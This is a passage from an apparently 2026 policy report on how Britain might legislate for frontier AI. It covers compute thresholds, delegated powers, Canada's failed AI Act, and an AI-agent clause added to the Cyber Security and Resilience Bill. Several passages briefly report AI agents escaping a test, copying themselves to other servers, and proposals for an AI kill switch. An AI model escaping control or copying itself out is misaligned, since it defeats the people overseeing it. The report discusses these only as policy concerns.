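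After that, widening the bill to cover copyright did the most damage. It tied safety rules that had few organised opponents to one of the bitterest disputes in British technology policy, which was still unresolved when ministers settled the 2026 legislative programme. Ministers could have separated the two again in March 2026, when they gave up their preferred option on copyright, but there is no public sign that they tried. This suggests that by then few people in government were pushing for the safety rules.

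The reorganisation came too late to explain any of this. It may help to explain why work lapsed in the summer of 2026, since it broke up the responsible department when departments would normally bid for bills in the next session. But Burnham also brought the AI minister into Cabinet meetings and later took charge of AI policy himself, so by November he had the authority to restart the work. He and his ministers gave policy reasons for waiting.

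### Should Labour have passed the short bill alone?

The main argument for doing so is timing. If ministers had introduced the bill in December 2024, as they intended, and it had moved at the median pace, it would have become law around the start of November 2025. Its first duties could have applied from January 2026, six months before the Hugging Face incident and eight months before the White House asked developers to withhold models from AISI. The duty would have been a small burden on companies, because the leading ones had already agreed to such testing in principle. It would probably have been popular too. In a survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in March 2025, 88% of respondents thought government should be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk.

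Supporters of a wider bill can answer that a short bill might have grown, because peers could have added copyright amendments to it, as they did to the data bill. That is a real risk, but by the end of 2026 waiting to solve copyright first had caused a far longer delay than the dispute over the data bill did.

They can also object, with more force, that a law on testing would have left out most of what the public encounters, such as unfair recruitment tools and sexualised deepfakes, and that governments rarely return to a subject soon after legislating on it. After an AI Act in 2025, a minister could have told the human rights committee that Parliament had already dealt with AI. But waiting did not get the committee its comprehensive bill either, and a regulator with experience of one narrow duty would have given Parliament better evidence for a second Act.

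The strongest objection to the short bill is that it might not have worked when it was needed. A duty tied to release in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1. Nor would it have stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping during a test, though AISI might have learned more about such models beforehand. Britain was also negotiating with Trump over tariffs in the spring of 2025, and a law aimed at a handful of mostly American companies could have been expensive at that point.

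The short bill still looks like the better choice, though by a smaller margin than the dates alone suggest. Its main weakness, a duty that began only with release in Britain, was a drafting flaw that officials or MPs could have corrected. The trade risk was serious in early 2025 and was a reason to delay the bill for some months, and perhaps to consult Washington on the text, but it did not require ministers to add copyright to it.

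## Dividing the law between the Act and later regulations

Suppose Parliament had passed Labour's short bill in 2025, with an access duty that applied only once a model was released in Britain. If that condition had been in the Act, ministers would have needed a second Act to cover a model like Mythos 5.1. Putting it in regulations would have let them widen the duty within weeks, but also narrow it just as quickly to please a company or an ally.

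An Act on frontier AI should generally settle who has to do what and what happens if they refuse, because MPs and peers can amend a bill but not regulations. Details that will change faster than Parliament can pass Acts are better left to ministers or a regulator. The hard cases are details that also decide which companies the law covers, such as a compute threshold.

### What to fix and what to delegate

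| Part of the law | Reasons to fix it in the Act | Reasons to delegate it | Sensible division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Courts use it to judge whether later regulations go too far | Almost none | Act |
| Who is covered | Companies can see whether the law binds them; courts need clear words before applying it abroad | New kinds of developer will appear | Description in the Act, additions by regulations |
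| Core duties | They compel companies and affect their rights | Nobody can foresee every duty that will be needed | First duties in the Act, with a narrow power to add more |
| Regulator | It needs independence, money and legal powers from the start | Expertise may move to another body | Act |
| Penalties | Parliament should decide how heavily the state can punish | Inflation; technical rules for calculating turnover | Maximum and right of appeal in the Act, calculation in regulations |
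| Technical tests | A test that a model must pass before release is law in all but name | Tests go out of date within months | Standard of safety in the Act or regulations, method left to AISI or a regulator |
| Thresholds | They decide whom the law binds | Training runs keep growing | First number in the Act, changes by regulations |
| Reporting forms | Almost none | Experience will show which questions are useful | Regulator |

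California defined the harm it wants to prevent in the statute itself. According to the National Law Review, a "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. New York uses the same definition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Thresholds like these reflect a political judgement about which harms matter, and better chips do not make them obsolete, so there is little reason to leave them to regulations.

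The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the nearest British model for the rest. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's memorandum *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, sent to a Lords committee in November 2025, sets out the case for each of the ten powers that the bill would delegate. The bill itself sets many of the initial thresholds and deadlines. It covers data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the centre only for its own business. It gives companies 24 hours to notify a significant incident and 72 hours to send a full report.

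Ministers could use regulations to bring further activities under the law, but only activities essential to the economy or daily life, and only after consultation and a vote in each House. They could also raise the maximum fine, though never above £17 million or 10% of a company's turnover, whichever is higher. The £17 million figure could change only to reflect inflation. The negative procedure is enough for that change, because the inflation limit leaves ministers very little discretion.

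The bill delegates far more power over duties. Clause 29 would let ministers impose requirements for almost any purpose connected with the security of the systems it covers, and its list of possible requirements is not exhaustive. That is easier to defend for cyber security than it would be for AI. Operators of essential services already have duties under the 2018 regulations, so MPs know roughly what new ones would look like. Developers of frontier models have no such duties in Britain, so MPs would be approving a similar clause for AI before anyone had written the rules.

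Ministers could also use regulations to choose new cyber regulators. An AI bill should name its regulator, because a new body has to hire staff and secure a budget before it can enforce anything. British Acts give powers to "the Secretary of State", which in law means any minister with that title, so the powers survive when a prime minister abolishes a department. Reorganisations of government are therefore not a good reason to leave the choice of regulator open.

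If the law only requires developers to give AISI access to their models, AISI can keep responsibility for writing the technical tests. But if a model must pass a test before its developer can sell it, whoever writes the test controls which models can be sold. In that case, Parliament should at least vote on how safe a model has to be, even if AISI decides how to measure it.

### Compute thresholds

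*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that thresholds often exempt some companies from compliance. Compute, the number of operations used to train a model, appeals to drafters as a threshold because a developer can calculate it before training begins. For a typical language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters in use, multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 model used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

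Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties. *Article 51* requires the European Commission to change this threshold by delegated act when necessary to keep up with the technology. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable.

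The two American state laws set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations (KPMG, 2026). In California, the Department of Technology recommends updates every year, but the legislature has to enact them, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). New York's threshold is also in the statute. The state's legislature can act quickly. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amending Act the following March, the IAPP reports, but the governor and legislature had agreed on the changes before the first Act was signed.

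The best public list of large models comes from the research institute Epoch AI, which named 33 that had probably passed 10^25 operations by about mid-2025. The table sorts that list by release date. The forecasts for 10^26 are from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), and the forecast for 10^25 is from GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

| Total number of models above the line | 10^25 (EU) | 10^26 (California, New York) |
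|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | about 4 | 0 |
| End of 2024 | about 21 | 0 |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| Start of 2026 (forecast) | – | 10 |
| Start of 2027 (forecast) | – | about 30 |
| 2028 (forecast) | 103 to 306 by the end of the year | 80 |
| 2030 (forecast) | – | more than 200 |

These counts are rough. Developers publish less about their training than they used to, so Epoch had to infer many of its figures from models' test scores. When Epoch checked this method, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Of the two models listed above 10^26, the estimate for xAI's Grok-3 is fairly certain and the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is a guess. Another eight models on the list have no numerical estimate. A law that depends on compute therefore also needs a duty on developers to report it, and preferably a power to check their reports. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*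 (2026), existing laws rely on figures that companies report themselves.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six times. At that rate, if a threshold were set at the compute used in the largest training run, the largest run about 17 months later would use ten times as much.

If only an Act could change the threshold, the change would take nearly 20 months in Britain from the department's first bid for a legislative slot, even if that bid succeeded. By then the largest training run would have grown about fourteenfold, or between ninefold and eighteenfold across Epoch's range. If ministers could make the change by regulations and took six months over the consultation and the vote, the largest run would only roughly double. On Epoch's forecast for models above 10^26 FLOP, a regulator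 that began 2026 with ten models to oversee would have between 30 and 80 before a new Act could change the threshold.

The growth may not continue at this pace. The largest training run known to Epoch is still Grok 4's, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, so either growth has slowed or developers have stopped disclosing enough to estimate it. More models also may not mean many more companies, because a few rich companies build most of the largest models, and California and New York apply their heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

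A fixed compute threshold can also miss capable models, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute, by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year on the estimates Epoch cites. At those rates, 10^25 operations would achieve after three years what previously took about 6 to 150 times as many. DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model rivalled OpenAI's o1 on many tests in January 2025, but it was built on V3, which was trained with only a third of the compute needed to reach the EU's threshold. A regulator that raised the threshold every year to keep its workload steady would leave increasingly capable models below it.

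A faster procedure for changing a threshold does not guarantee that anyone will use it. In July 2025 Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would brief EU governments in September on plans to update the threshold, which France and Germany wanted raised to spare local companies. In February 2026 the Commission made a review one of its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that it had still not committed to a change, and the threshold was still 10^25 at the end of July. The delay has kept more models under the law, so people who worry mainly about safety may not mind it.

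A British Act could avoid some of this by setting the first compute threshold, stating its purpose, and requiring ministers to review it every year and publish AISI's advice. It could also let ministers designate a model below the threshold based on evidence of its capabilities. Another option is to set the threshold by formula, such as one tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Epoch expects about 11 notable models to meet that threshold in 2030, though its scenarios range from 3 to 56. Developers do not know how much compute their rivals have used, so a regulator would have to publish the resulting figure each year.

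### Skeleton bills and Henry VIII powers

A drafter who delegates too much produces a skeleton bill. On 24 November 2021 two House of Lords committees published reports criticising the practice: the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *Democracy Denied?* (2021) and the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Government by Diktat*. According to UK Parliament's *Lords warn* (2021), the committees complained that governments of every party had taken to putting broad powers in bills and filling in the policy later, when Parliament could do little about it. They suspected that departments sometimes did so because they had not finished working out the policy. They also found that ministers were making rules, under names such as "protocols" or "directions", that had legal effect but often received no parliamentary oversight.

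Parliament's record on regulations supports the complaint. Between 1950 and mid-2022, the two Houses rejected well under one in a thousand of the instruments they could have rejected. The Hansard Society found that ministers used the urgent procedure, which let them act without waiting for Parliament's approval, for a fifth of the 555 coronavirus instruments laid by the end of 2020. It thought they had abused the idea of urgency.

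Critics worry most about Henry VIII powers, which let ministers change Acts of Parliament by regulations. In early 2023 the Lords voted down an attempt to let the police restrict protests that caused "more than minor" disruption. A few months later the home secretary made the same change by regulations, using a power to clarify the meaning of "serious disruption" in an older Act. The police had been using the new rules for months when the High Court quashed the regulations in 2024, ruling that "serious" could not mean "more than minor". The government lost its appeal the next year.

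Clause 37 of the cyber bill is a less dramatic example. It gives Parliament 40 days to consider a draft code of practice, then lets ministers change that procedure by regulations. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology explained that the 40 days might prove unworkable. Both Houses would have to approve the change, but it is odd to give ministers a power to shorten the time Parliament has to check their work.

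Ministers replied to the committees in January 2022, in the UK Government's *Democracy Denied?* (2022), and have continued to take wide powers since. Their best argument is that lacking such powers can be worse, as it was when Brexit left them unable to update the 2018 cyber regulations. In 2024 criminals attacked a supplier to the health service, forcing the service to postpone more than 11,000 appointments and procedures, and another attack, on a payroll contractor, exposed the records of 27,000 military personnel, reservists and veterans. The department wrote in its memorandum that relying on Acts to respond to such threats was "so impractical that it could be considered dangerous". It added that ministers could use clause 29 only for the purposes listed in the bill, and that new duties would need consultation and a vote.

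This argument supports a power to update existing rules more strongly than it supports passing a law before ministers know what they want it to do. Passing a law that early is the greater danger with AI. Labour went two years without settling what its frontier AI bill should contain. A skeleton bill would have let it legislate anyway, and developers would have faced an Act with no duties in it until ministers agreed on some.

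### Safeguards on delegated powers

Parliament can make a wide power safer by writing criteria into it. The cyber bill, for example, requires a new activity to be essential to the economy or daily life. For frontier AI, the Act could let ministers add a duty only if it would reduce a risk of the kind the Act defines, and raise the compute threshold only if AISI had advised that the models no longer covered were unlikely to cause harm of that kind. Courts can enforce criteria, so a company or campaign group could challenge a minister who ignored them.

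Duties to consult are common but vary in strength. The cyber bill requires ministers to consult "such persons as the Secretary of State considers appropriate", which lets them choose who comments on their plans. An AI Act could name AISI, the data protection regulator and independent researchers, and require ministers to publish the advice they receive. Published advice would also help MPs, since a joint report by the Institute for Government and the Bennett Institute found that parliamentary scrutiny of legislation lacks expert input. This is a particular problem when a committee has 90 minutes to consider a regulation about training compute.

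Affirmative votes rarely block regulations, but they force ministers to defend a change in public, and occasionally the government risks losing. In December 2021 so many Conservative MPs opposed the government's plan for Covid passes that the prime minister, despite a majority of about 80, needed Labour's votes to pass it. For the most important regulations, an Act can require a slower procedure, usually called super-affirmative. The minister publishes a draft and waits about 60 days for committees to comment. The minister must then consider their comments, and can still change the text, before asking for a vote.

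A sunset clause makes a law or a power expire on a set date unless Parliament renews it. The Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023 gave ministers very wide powers to replace laws inherited from the EU, but most of those powers expired in June 2026. Sunsets can become a formality. MPs had to vote every six months on whether to keep the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act 2020, and they kept them every time. A sunset can also do harm if it applies to the wrong provision. If AISI's right of access expired during a crowded parliamentary session, developers could lawfully refuse access until Parliament found time to pass another bill. A sunset is better suited to the power to add new duties, because ministers will need that power most in the first few years, while they learn what the original Act missed.

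Review clauses only require the government to report on how a law is working. The cyber bill would make ministers set objectives for the legislation, assess whether it has met them, and list the regulations they have made. Such reports are easy to ignore. They are more useful if the Act schedules the review a few months before a power expires, so that MPs have evidence when they decide whether to renew it.

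In the second half of 2024, the Lords committee on delegated powers called the Product Regulation and Metrology Bill a skeleton bill, and peers pressed ministers to change it. Ministers kept the basic design but added a duty to consult and agreed that Parliament would vote on more of the regulations. These changes improved the bill but did not put any more of the policy into the Act itself.

### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

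Canada's government tried to legislate for AI before it had decided whom to regulate. In June 2022 it introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as the third part of Bill C-27, which was mostly about privacy. Companies responsible for a "high-impact system" would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm or biased results, keep records, publish a plain description of the system, and tell the minister if the system was likely to cause serious harm. The bill defined a high-impact system as one that met criteria set by regulations, which did not exist.

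Regulations were also to settle how companies should assess their systems, what they had to do to reduce the risks, and how the administrative fines would work. The bill itself set the criminal penalties. For the worst offences, a company could have faced a fine of C$25 million or 5% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. MPs were therefore being asked to approve severe penalties without knowing which companies might face them.

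Academics, civil society groups and some businesses objected. The government had held no public consultation on the AI part before introducing it. The minister of innovation, whose job included promoting the industry, would also have enforced the Act, with help from a commissioner in the same ministry. The government responded in March 2023 with a companion document describing the kinds of system it had in mind. It expected the consultations and drafting to take about two years after Royal Assent, so the law would not apply before 2025.

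In November 2023, 17 months after introducing the bill, the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent a parliamentary committee a long set of amendments. They listed seven classes of high-impact system, including those used in hiring, health care, policing and the courts. They would also have created separate duties for general-purpose systems and given the commissioner more independence. The committee had already begun its hearings. It started going through the bill clause by clause in spring 2024 but got stuck on the privacy sections and never reached the AI part. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and suspended Parliament, and the bill died.

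The skeleton design was one of several causes. The government had no majority in the Commons, and the privacy reforms that came first in the bill were also controversial. But the missing definitions delayed the bill by at least several months and gave opponents a fair reason not to hurry. If the seven classes had been in the bill from the start, the committee could have begun work on them when it received the bill in April 2023. Even if Parliament had passed the bill in January 2025, companies would probably not have faced its main duties until about 2027, because the government would still have had to write the regulations.

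### How long the second stage takes

This second stage can take a long time even when nothing goes badly wrong. The table gives the time from Royal Assent to the first main duties on companies under British Acts.

| Act | Royal Assent | First main duties | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 | November 2021 | October 2022 | 10 |
| Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 | December 2022 | April 2024 | 17 |
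| Online Safety Act 2023 | October 2023 | March 2025 | 17 |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | May 2024 | second half of 2027 (planned) | 37 to 43 |

The Online Safety Act left most of the practical detail to Ofcom's codes. Ofcom began consulting on the first of them two weeks after Royal Assent, published the final versions in December 2024, and gave companies three months to assess the risk of illegal content on their services. The duty to deal with that content began on 17 March 2025. Most of the duties to protect children followed in July, 21 months after the Act passed. Ofcom had been preparing since ministers chose it as the regulator in 2020, a head start that a new AI regulator would not have.

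The Act also left regulations to set the threshold for the extra duties on the largest services. Ministers had to decide, on Ofcom's advice, how many users and which features would put a company in that group. The regulations took effect in February 2025, 16 months after Royal Assent. The foundation behind Wikipedia then challenged them in court, fearing that the duties would force it to verify the identity of its volunteers. It lost that August, but by then Ofcom had postponed publishing its list of the companies covered from that summer to July 2026. Leaving the threshold to regulations makes it easier to change later, but can delay the first version by well over a year.

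Simple duties can start much sooner. Ofcom's powers to demand information from companies came into force in January 2024, less than three months after Royal Assent, because they did not depend on a code. In October 2025, Ofcom issued its first fine under the Act, £20,000, to the message board 4chan for ignoring a request for information. A duty to give AISI access to a model is more like a duty to answer such a request than a duty to keep illegal content off a social network.

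The Automated Vehicles Act is taking longer because it needs a whole system for approving vehicles, licensing operators and investigating accidents, and the Department for Transport has had to consult on each part. In June 2025 ministers decided to use one section early, so that companies could run small pilots of driverless taxis from spring 2026. The wait has mainly been a commercial problem, because companies cannot put fully driverless cars into general service until the system is ready, so the public is not exposed to unapproved vehicles. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, can release models freely until the duties begin, so delay at the second stage is much more harmful for AI than for cars.

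How the law is divided between the Act and later regulations could decide whether the duties ever begin. If a bill introduced in May 2027 became law at the end of March 2028, and its duties took another 17 months to start, as they did under the Online Safety Act, they would start at the end of August 2029, after the deadline for the next general election. A different government might have to make the regulations, and it could choose not to. If the Act itself contained the access duty, the first threshold and the deadline for reporting incidents, those provisions could take effect about two months after Royal Assent, in the early summer of 2028. Ministers could use the following year to write the regulations that need more thought.

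## Adding AI powers to a bill already before Parliament

A minister who cannot get a slot for an AI bill can try to add AI clauses to another bill already in Parliament. That bill has its own drafters, officials and days for debate, so an extra clause may take up only an hour or two in each House. The minister still needs colleagues to agree the policy, but does not have to compete for a place in the annual legislative programme. Governments of every party do this. At Westminster, a bill with too many unrelated additions is known as a "Christmas tree bill".

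In October 2026, five months after a King's Speech with no AI bill, ministers proposed adding a clause on AI agents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

### Which amendments a bill can take

The main limit on adding AI powers to a bill is the bill's subject. In the Commons, an amendment must fall within the bill's scope, which depends on the purposes of the text MPs approved in principle at second reading. The Speaker or the committee's chair, advised by clerks, will not call an amendment outside that scope. In the Lords, an amendment must be relevant to the bill's subject. Nobody there has the power to rule an amendment out, but the clerks advise on relevance and peers normally follow their advice.

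Ministers also have to table any late additions by report stage in the second House. Peers can raise new subjects at committee and report stage, but at third reading they should only tidy up the text, settle remaining doubts or carry out promises that ministers made earlier. After that, the two Houses debate only their remaining differences.

The cyber bill is about the computer systems behind activities that are essential to the economy or daily life. A rule about an uncontrolled AI agent in a hospital's network would easily fit that subject, but a rule requiring developers to check whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside it and need a different bill.

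### The bill's progress

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | The King's Speech promises the bill |
| 12 November 2025 | Introduction in the Commons |
| 6 January 2026 | Commons second reading |
| February 2026 | Commons committee stage |
| 16 June 2026 | Commons report stage and third reading |
| 14 July 2026 | Lords second reading |
| 1 September 2026 | Lords committee stage begins |
| 19 October 2026 | Ministers table the clause on AI agents |
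| 26 October 2026 | Lords report stage |
| 2 November 2026 | Lords third reading |
| 24 November 2026 | The Commons considers the Lords amendments |

The bill was still not law in early December. According to Business Quarter, the Lords was due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, so MPs had not accepted everything peers had sent them. The disagreement was probably not about AI. Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the Lords defeated the government twice in October, on regular reviews of the legislation and on a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cyber security. An AI clause added to a bill on another subject can be delayed by disputes unrelated to AI.

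The cyber bill was also a slow vehicle for AI powers. Martin says it was in development for more than five years, and MPs considered the Lords amendments 28 months after the King's Speech.

### From refusal to a government clause

PauseAI UK (2026), which wants to halt the development of frontier AI, proposed amendments to the Commons committee on the bill in January 2026, long before ministers moved to add AI powers to it. If ministers had drafted a clause in January, MPs could have examined it line by line.

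Peers tried next, and UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows what they had proposed by 26 August. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones wanted to add "an AI product or service" to the digital services that the bill regulates, which already include search engines. They said this was meant to establish whether the bill already covered large language models and AI agents. The change would have covered developers because of what they sold, regardless of who their customers were. Baroness Kidron also wanted to let the data protection regulator or AISI bring in companies that would otherwise be too small, if their services posed a disproportionate risk. Lord Tarassenko proposed that digital service providers should follow AISI's guidance when they relied on AI.

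UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) mentions another proposed clause, headed "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers", which would have made the institute something close to a regulator.

In early September, ministers in the Lords Grand Committee rejected amendments covering AI developers. They could not be defeated there, because a Grand Committee does not vote and a single objection stops an amendment. Peers can vote at report stage, and the government could lose because it has no majority in the Lords.

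By 12 October the government had changed its position. Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how the bill could protect against "loss of control risks", the danger that AI systems act outside human control. Ministers tabled their own clause a week later, one week before report stage. The prospect of another defeat probably influenced them, and the September dispute over AISI's access to models may have too. Either way, the peers whose amendments failed had helped to bring about the government's clause.

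### What the clause allows

The clause lets ministers make regulations to deal with AI agents that escape oversight or control. The regulations can provide for inspections, tests and penalties. Ministers must consult before making them, and both Houses must approve them.

The clause does not require companies to do anything. It also leaves important definitions to ministers, which matters more for AI than for a familiar technology. An agent that deletes a file it was told to leave alone has, in a sense, escaped control, and so has one that copies itself to another company's servers. Operators might have to report thousands of trivial faults if the regulations covered both, but covering only the second might exclude the near misses that Narayan said he wanted to learn from.

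Parliament could have put the central case in the Act, such as an agent entering or altering a computer system without authority, and let ministers add other cases as agents changed.

Enforcement of AI rules could follow the bill's existing provisions. *Memorandum from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) describes regulations under which regulators could inspect companies, gather evidence, run tests and interview people. Regulations that include fines must also include a right of appeal. Regulators could charge companies for the cost of supervising them, which would help a regulator that needed to hire AI specialists.

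### Does it reach developers abroad?

Smith claims that the clause reaches AI companies anywhere in the world. This claim rests on the example of an energy company or data centre that uses an AI model, whose developer could then come under the bill as a "critical supplier".

The bill lets ministers impose duties on companies "whether or not established in the UK", in the words of DSIT's memorandum. The Serious Fraud Office lost the KBR case because Parliament had not made clear that a power applied overseas, and the bill deals with that problem.

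But a developer needs a close connection with an essential service in Britain. Under the bill, a regulator can designate a company as a critical supplier only if:

- it supplies goods or services to a provider of essential or digital services;
- it relies on network and information systems to do so; and
- an incident affecting those systems could cause disruption with a significant impact on the economy or daily life.

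Ministers can also make regulations for companies whose supplies are "activity-critical", meaning that an essential activity would be at risk of disruption without those supplies. This might well include a company whose AI agent helps to balance the electricity grid. It would probably not include the developer of a chatbot that hospital staff use to tidy up letters, because the hospital could manage without it.

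Many organisations buy AI through a cloud platform or a software company, which may put the developer beyond the bill's reach. UK Parliament's *Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* includes a proposal from Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones to let regulators designate companies that supply essential services "through one or more intermediaries". They explained that it would cover dependencies beyond immediate contractual suppliers, which implies that the bill did not already cover them. Ministers might be able to go further through regulations on activity-critical supplies, but a developer could challenge those regulations in court.

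Smith's claim is weakest for open-weight models. If an energy company downloads a model that a Chinese developer has published for anyone to use, the two may have no contract and the developer may not know the company exists. It is doubtful that this counts as supplying an essential service, and even if it does, British officials would find it hard to inspect the developer or collect a fine. They could put duties on the energy company instead.

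The Hugging Face breach in July shows another limit. OpenAI's models escaped from a test, and no British hospital or power company was using them for an essential service at the time. Regulations could cover a similar incident only if OpenAI were a critical supplier and ministers had extended the rules to its internal tests. Even then, a court might question whether those tests were related to the systems behind an essential service.

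So the clause can reach a developer in California, but only because of the developer's role in supplying essential services in Britain. That is much narrower than a right for AISI to test every frontier model before release.

Smith also worries that regulation will delay British access to new models, citing GovAI's finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain has never had a law on frontier AI, so such a law cannot explain the 7%. The gap of four percentage points between Britain and the EU is a better guide to how many more releases developers might delay or withhold under heavier regulation, though it may also reflect differences in data protection and competition law.

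### Orders to customers and a shutdown power

Government amendments in UK Parliament's September list would give ministers a second way to deal with foreign developers, through their customers. Ministers could direct an operator of an essential service to restrict, remove or stop using another company's products if those products posed a risk to national security, wherever the supplier was based. Ministers would have to consider the order necessary and proportionate. They would also have to consult both companies where practicable, unless national security prevented it.

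Ministers have already used a power like this, under the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, to order telecoms companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. A similar order about an AI model would be easier to enforce than an inspection in California or Beijing, because the company that had to obey would be operating in Britain. That company would also bear most of the cost. A water company that had built its fault detection around one model, for example, might need months to replace that model.

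Some parliamentarians wanted a broader power. Alex Sobel, the MP who introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, proposed an amendment to the cyber bill that would have created a power to shut down AI systems, but it failed. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers called in September for emergency powers including an "AI kill switch". The article's objection is that Britain would still depend on foreign technology. A hospital that relied on a model would lose access to it if ministers switched it off.

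The cyber bill may already do part of what Sobel wanted. It lets ministers direct regulated companies, which would include the operators of most large data centres, to act against threats to national security. Ministers might therefore be able to order a British data centre to stop running a dangerous system. They could not use the order to stop a copy running in Texas, and the power might not cover a danger to the public that did not also threaten national security. An express shutdown power could settle doubts about what the bill covers before an emergency.

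### Late scrutiny

Ministers tabled the AI clause after the bill had been in Parliament for eleven months. The Commons committee had received about 40 written submissions, including from Microsoft, Cloudflare and the security company CrowdStrike, but none could comment on the clause because they were all written before it existed. Peers had a week to read it before report stage.

Smith predicted that the Lords debate on 26 October would be the only real chance to examine the clause. MPs could also examine it on 24 November, when the Lords amendments came back to them, but much less thoroughly than at a committee stage. MPs consider Lords amendments in a short debate, often many at once, and take no evidence from outside experts.

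The Lords committee on delegated powers had reported on the bill on 21 July, three months before ministers tabled the clause. Its recommendations covered two Henry VIII powers, one over codes of practice (clause 37) and one letting ministers change what their own reports on the legislation must cover. Lord Clement-Jones responded with amendments to remove both, according to UK Parliament's list. Those powers are minor compared with one that lets ministers decide what counts as an AI agent escaping control. The committee can also report on government amendments, but a week leaves little time for it to do so and for peers to act on its advice.

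Consultation on the regulations could make up for some of this. Developers, hospitals and researchers will be able to comment on actual rules, which may be more useful than commenting on a broad power. But consultation will not give MPs and peers another chance to shape the power itself.

### Scattered law

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 is an easier case for adding AI provisions to another bill. It makes it an offence to possess, make or supply an AI tool designed to produce sexual images of children. While the bill was in Parliament, ministers added a way to authorise developers and child protection organisations to test whether models can produce such images, because the tests could otherwise be a crime. They also added a power to make regulations extending the Online Safety Act 2023 to more AI-generated illegal content, partly to deal with chatbots that the Act had missed.

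The new offence fits well in a criminal justice bill. It applies to conduct that almost everyone agrees should be illegal, and the police and courts already know how to enforce similar offences. The power over chatbots fits less well, because it lets ministers change the scope of a complicated regulatory system, and the bill is mostly about crime.

If Britain keeps adding AI powers to other bills, a developer will have to find its duties in laws on policing, online safety, data protection and cyber security, with different definitions of AI and different regulators. The cyber bill alone involves 12 sectoral regulators, according to a note by Lord Ravensdale in UK Parliament's August list. He wanted common criteria for deciding which suppliers are critical. Without them, the energy regulator might designate a developer whose model the health regulator had decided not to act on.

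Large developers can pay lawyers to deal with this. The gaps are a bigger problem than the inconvenience, since each host bill covers only the part of the subject within its scope. No recent bill has been about training frontier models or releasing their weights, so this method is least likely to cover them.

### When the first regulations could bind

If the two Houses settle their differences quickly, the cyber bill could become law in December 2026 or January 2027, about three months after the AI clause was published. A dedicated AI bill introduced in May 2027 and moving at the median pace would become law around the end of March 2028, so using the cyber bill would save about 15 months.

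This route may save much less time in bringing the duties themselves into force. Most of the cyber bill takes effect only when ministers make commencement regulations, and the law firm Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes that many of its main reforms need further secondary legislation. The government had planned to consult on implementation during 2026, according to *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*, from the aerospace and defence trade body ADS. The AI clause came too late for officials to do the same groundwork. They still have to settle the definitions, consult, consider the responses, draft the regulations and get them through both Houses.

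The first duties under the Telecommunications (Security) Act began ten months after it became law, and those under the Online Safety Act began after 17 months. If the cyber bill becomes law in December and its first AI duties take a similar time, they will begin between October 2027 and May 2028. The later date is more likely, because ministers have not yet said what an agent escaping control means in practice. A dedicated Act could impose duties at about the same time, in early summer 2028, if Parliament wrote them into the Act itself.

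Ministers might also never make the regulations. In 2017 Parliament passed an Act that required pornography websites to check users' ages. The government delayed the scheme several times and abandoned it in 2019 without bringing the duty into force. The AI clause gives ministers a power, so they could lawfully leave it unused. One more sentence in the bill, requiring ministers to lay draft regulations before Parliament within a year of Royal Assent, would have made the October 2027 date more realistic.

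## The European Union and South Korea: the Act first, the detail later

The European Union and South Korea each passed a full AI Act that fixed when its duties would begin, and left officials, outside experts and standards bodies to write much of the detail before then. British ministers, by contrast, set no deadline for making regulations when they added AI powers to the cyber bill.

### The EU's timetable

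The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member governments, agreed its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament agreed its own in June 2023. Negotiators agreed a common text that December, and both institutions had approved it by May 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the proposal. The drafters had few models to copy, because regulators elsewhere had mostly issued non-binding advice such as ethics guidelines, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*.

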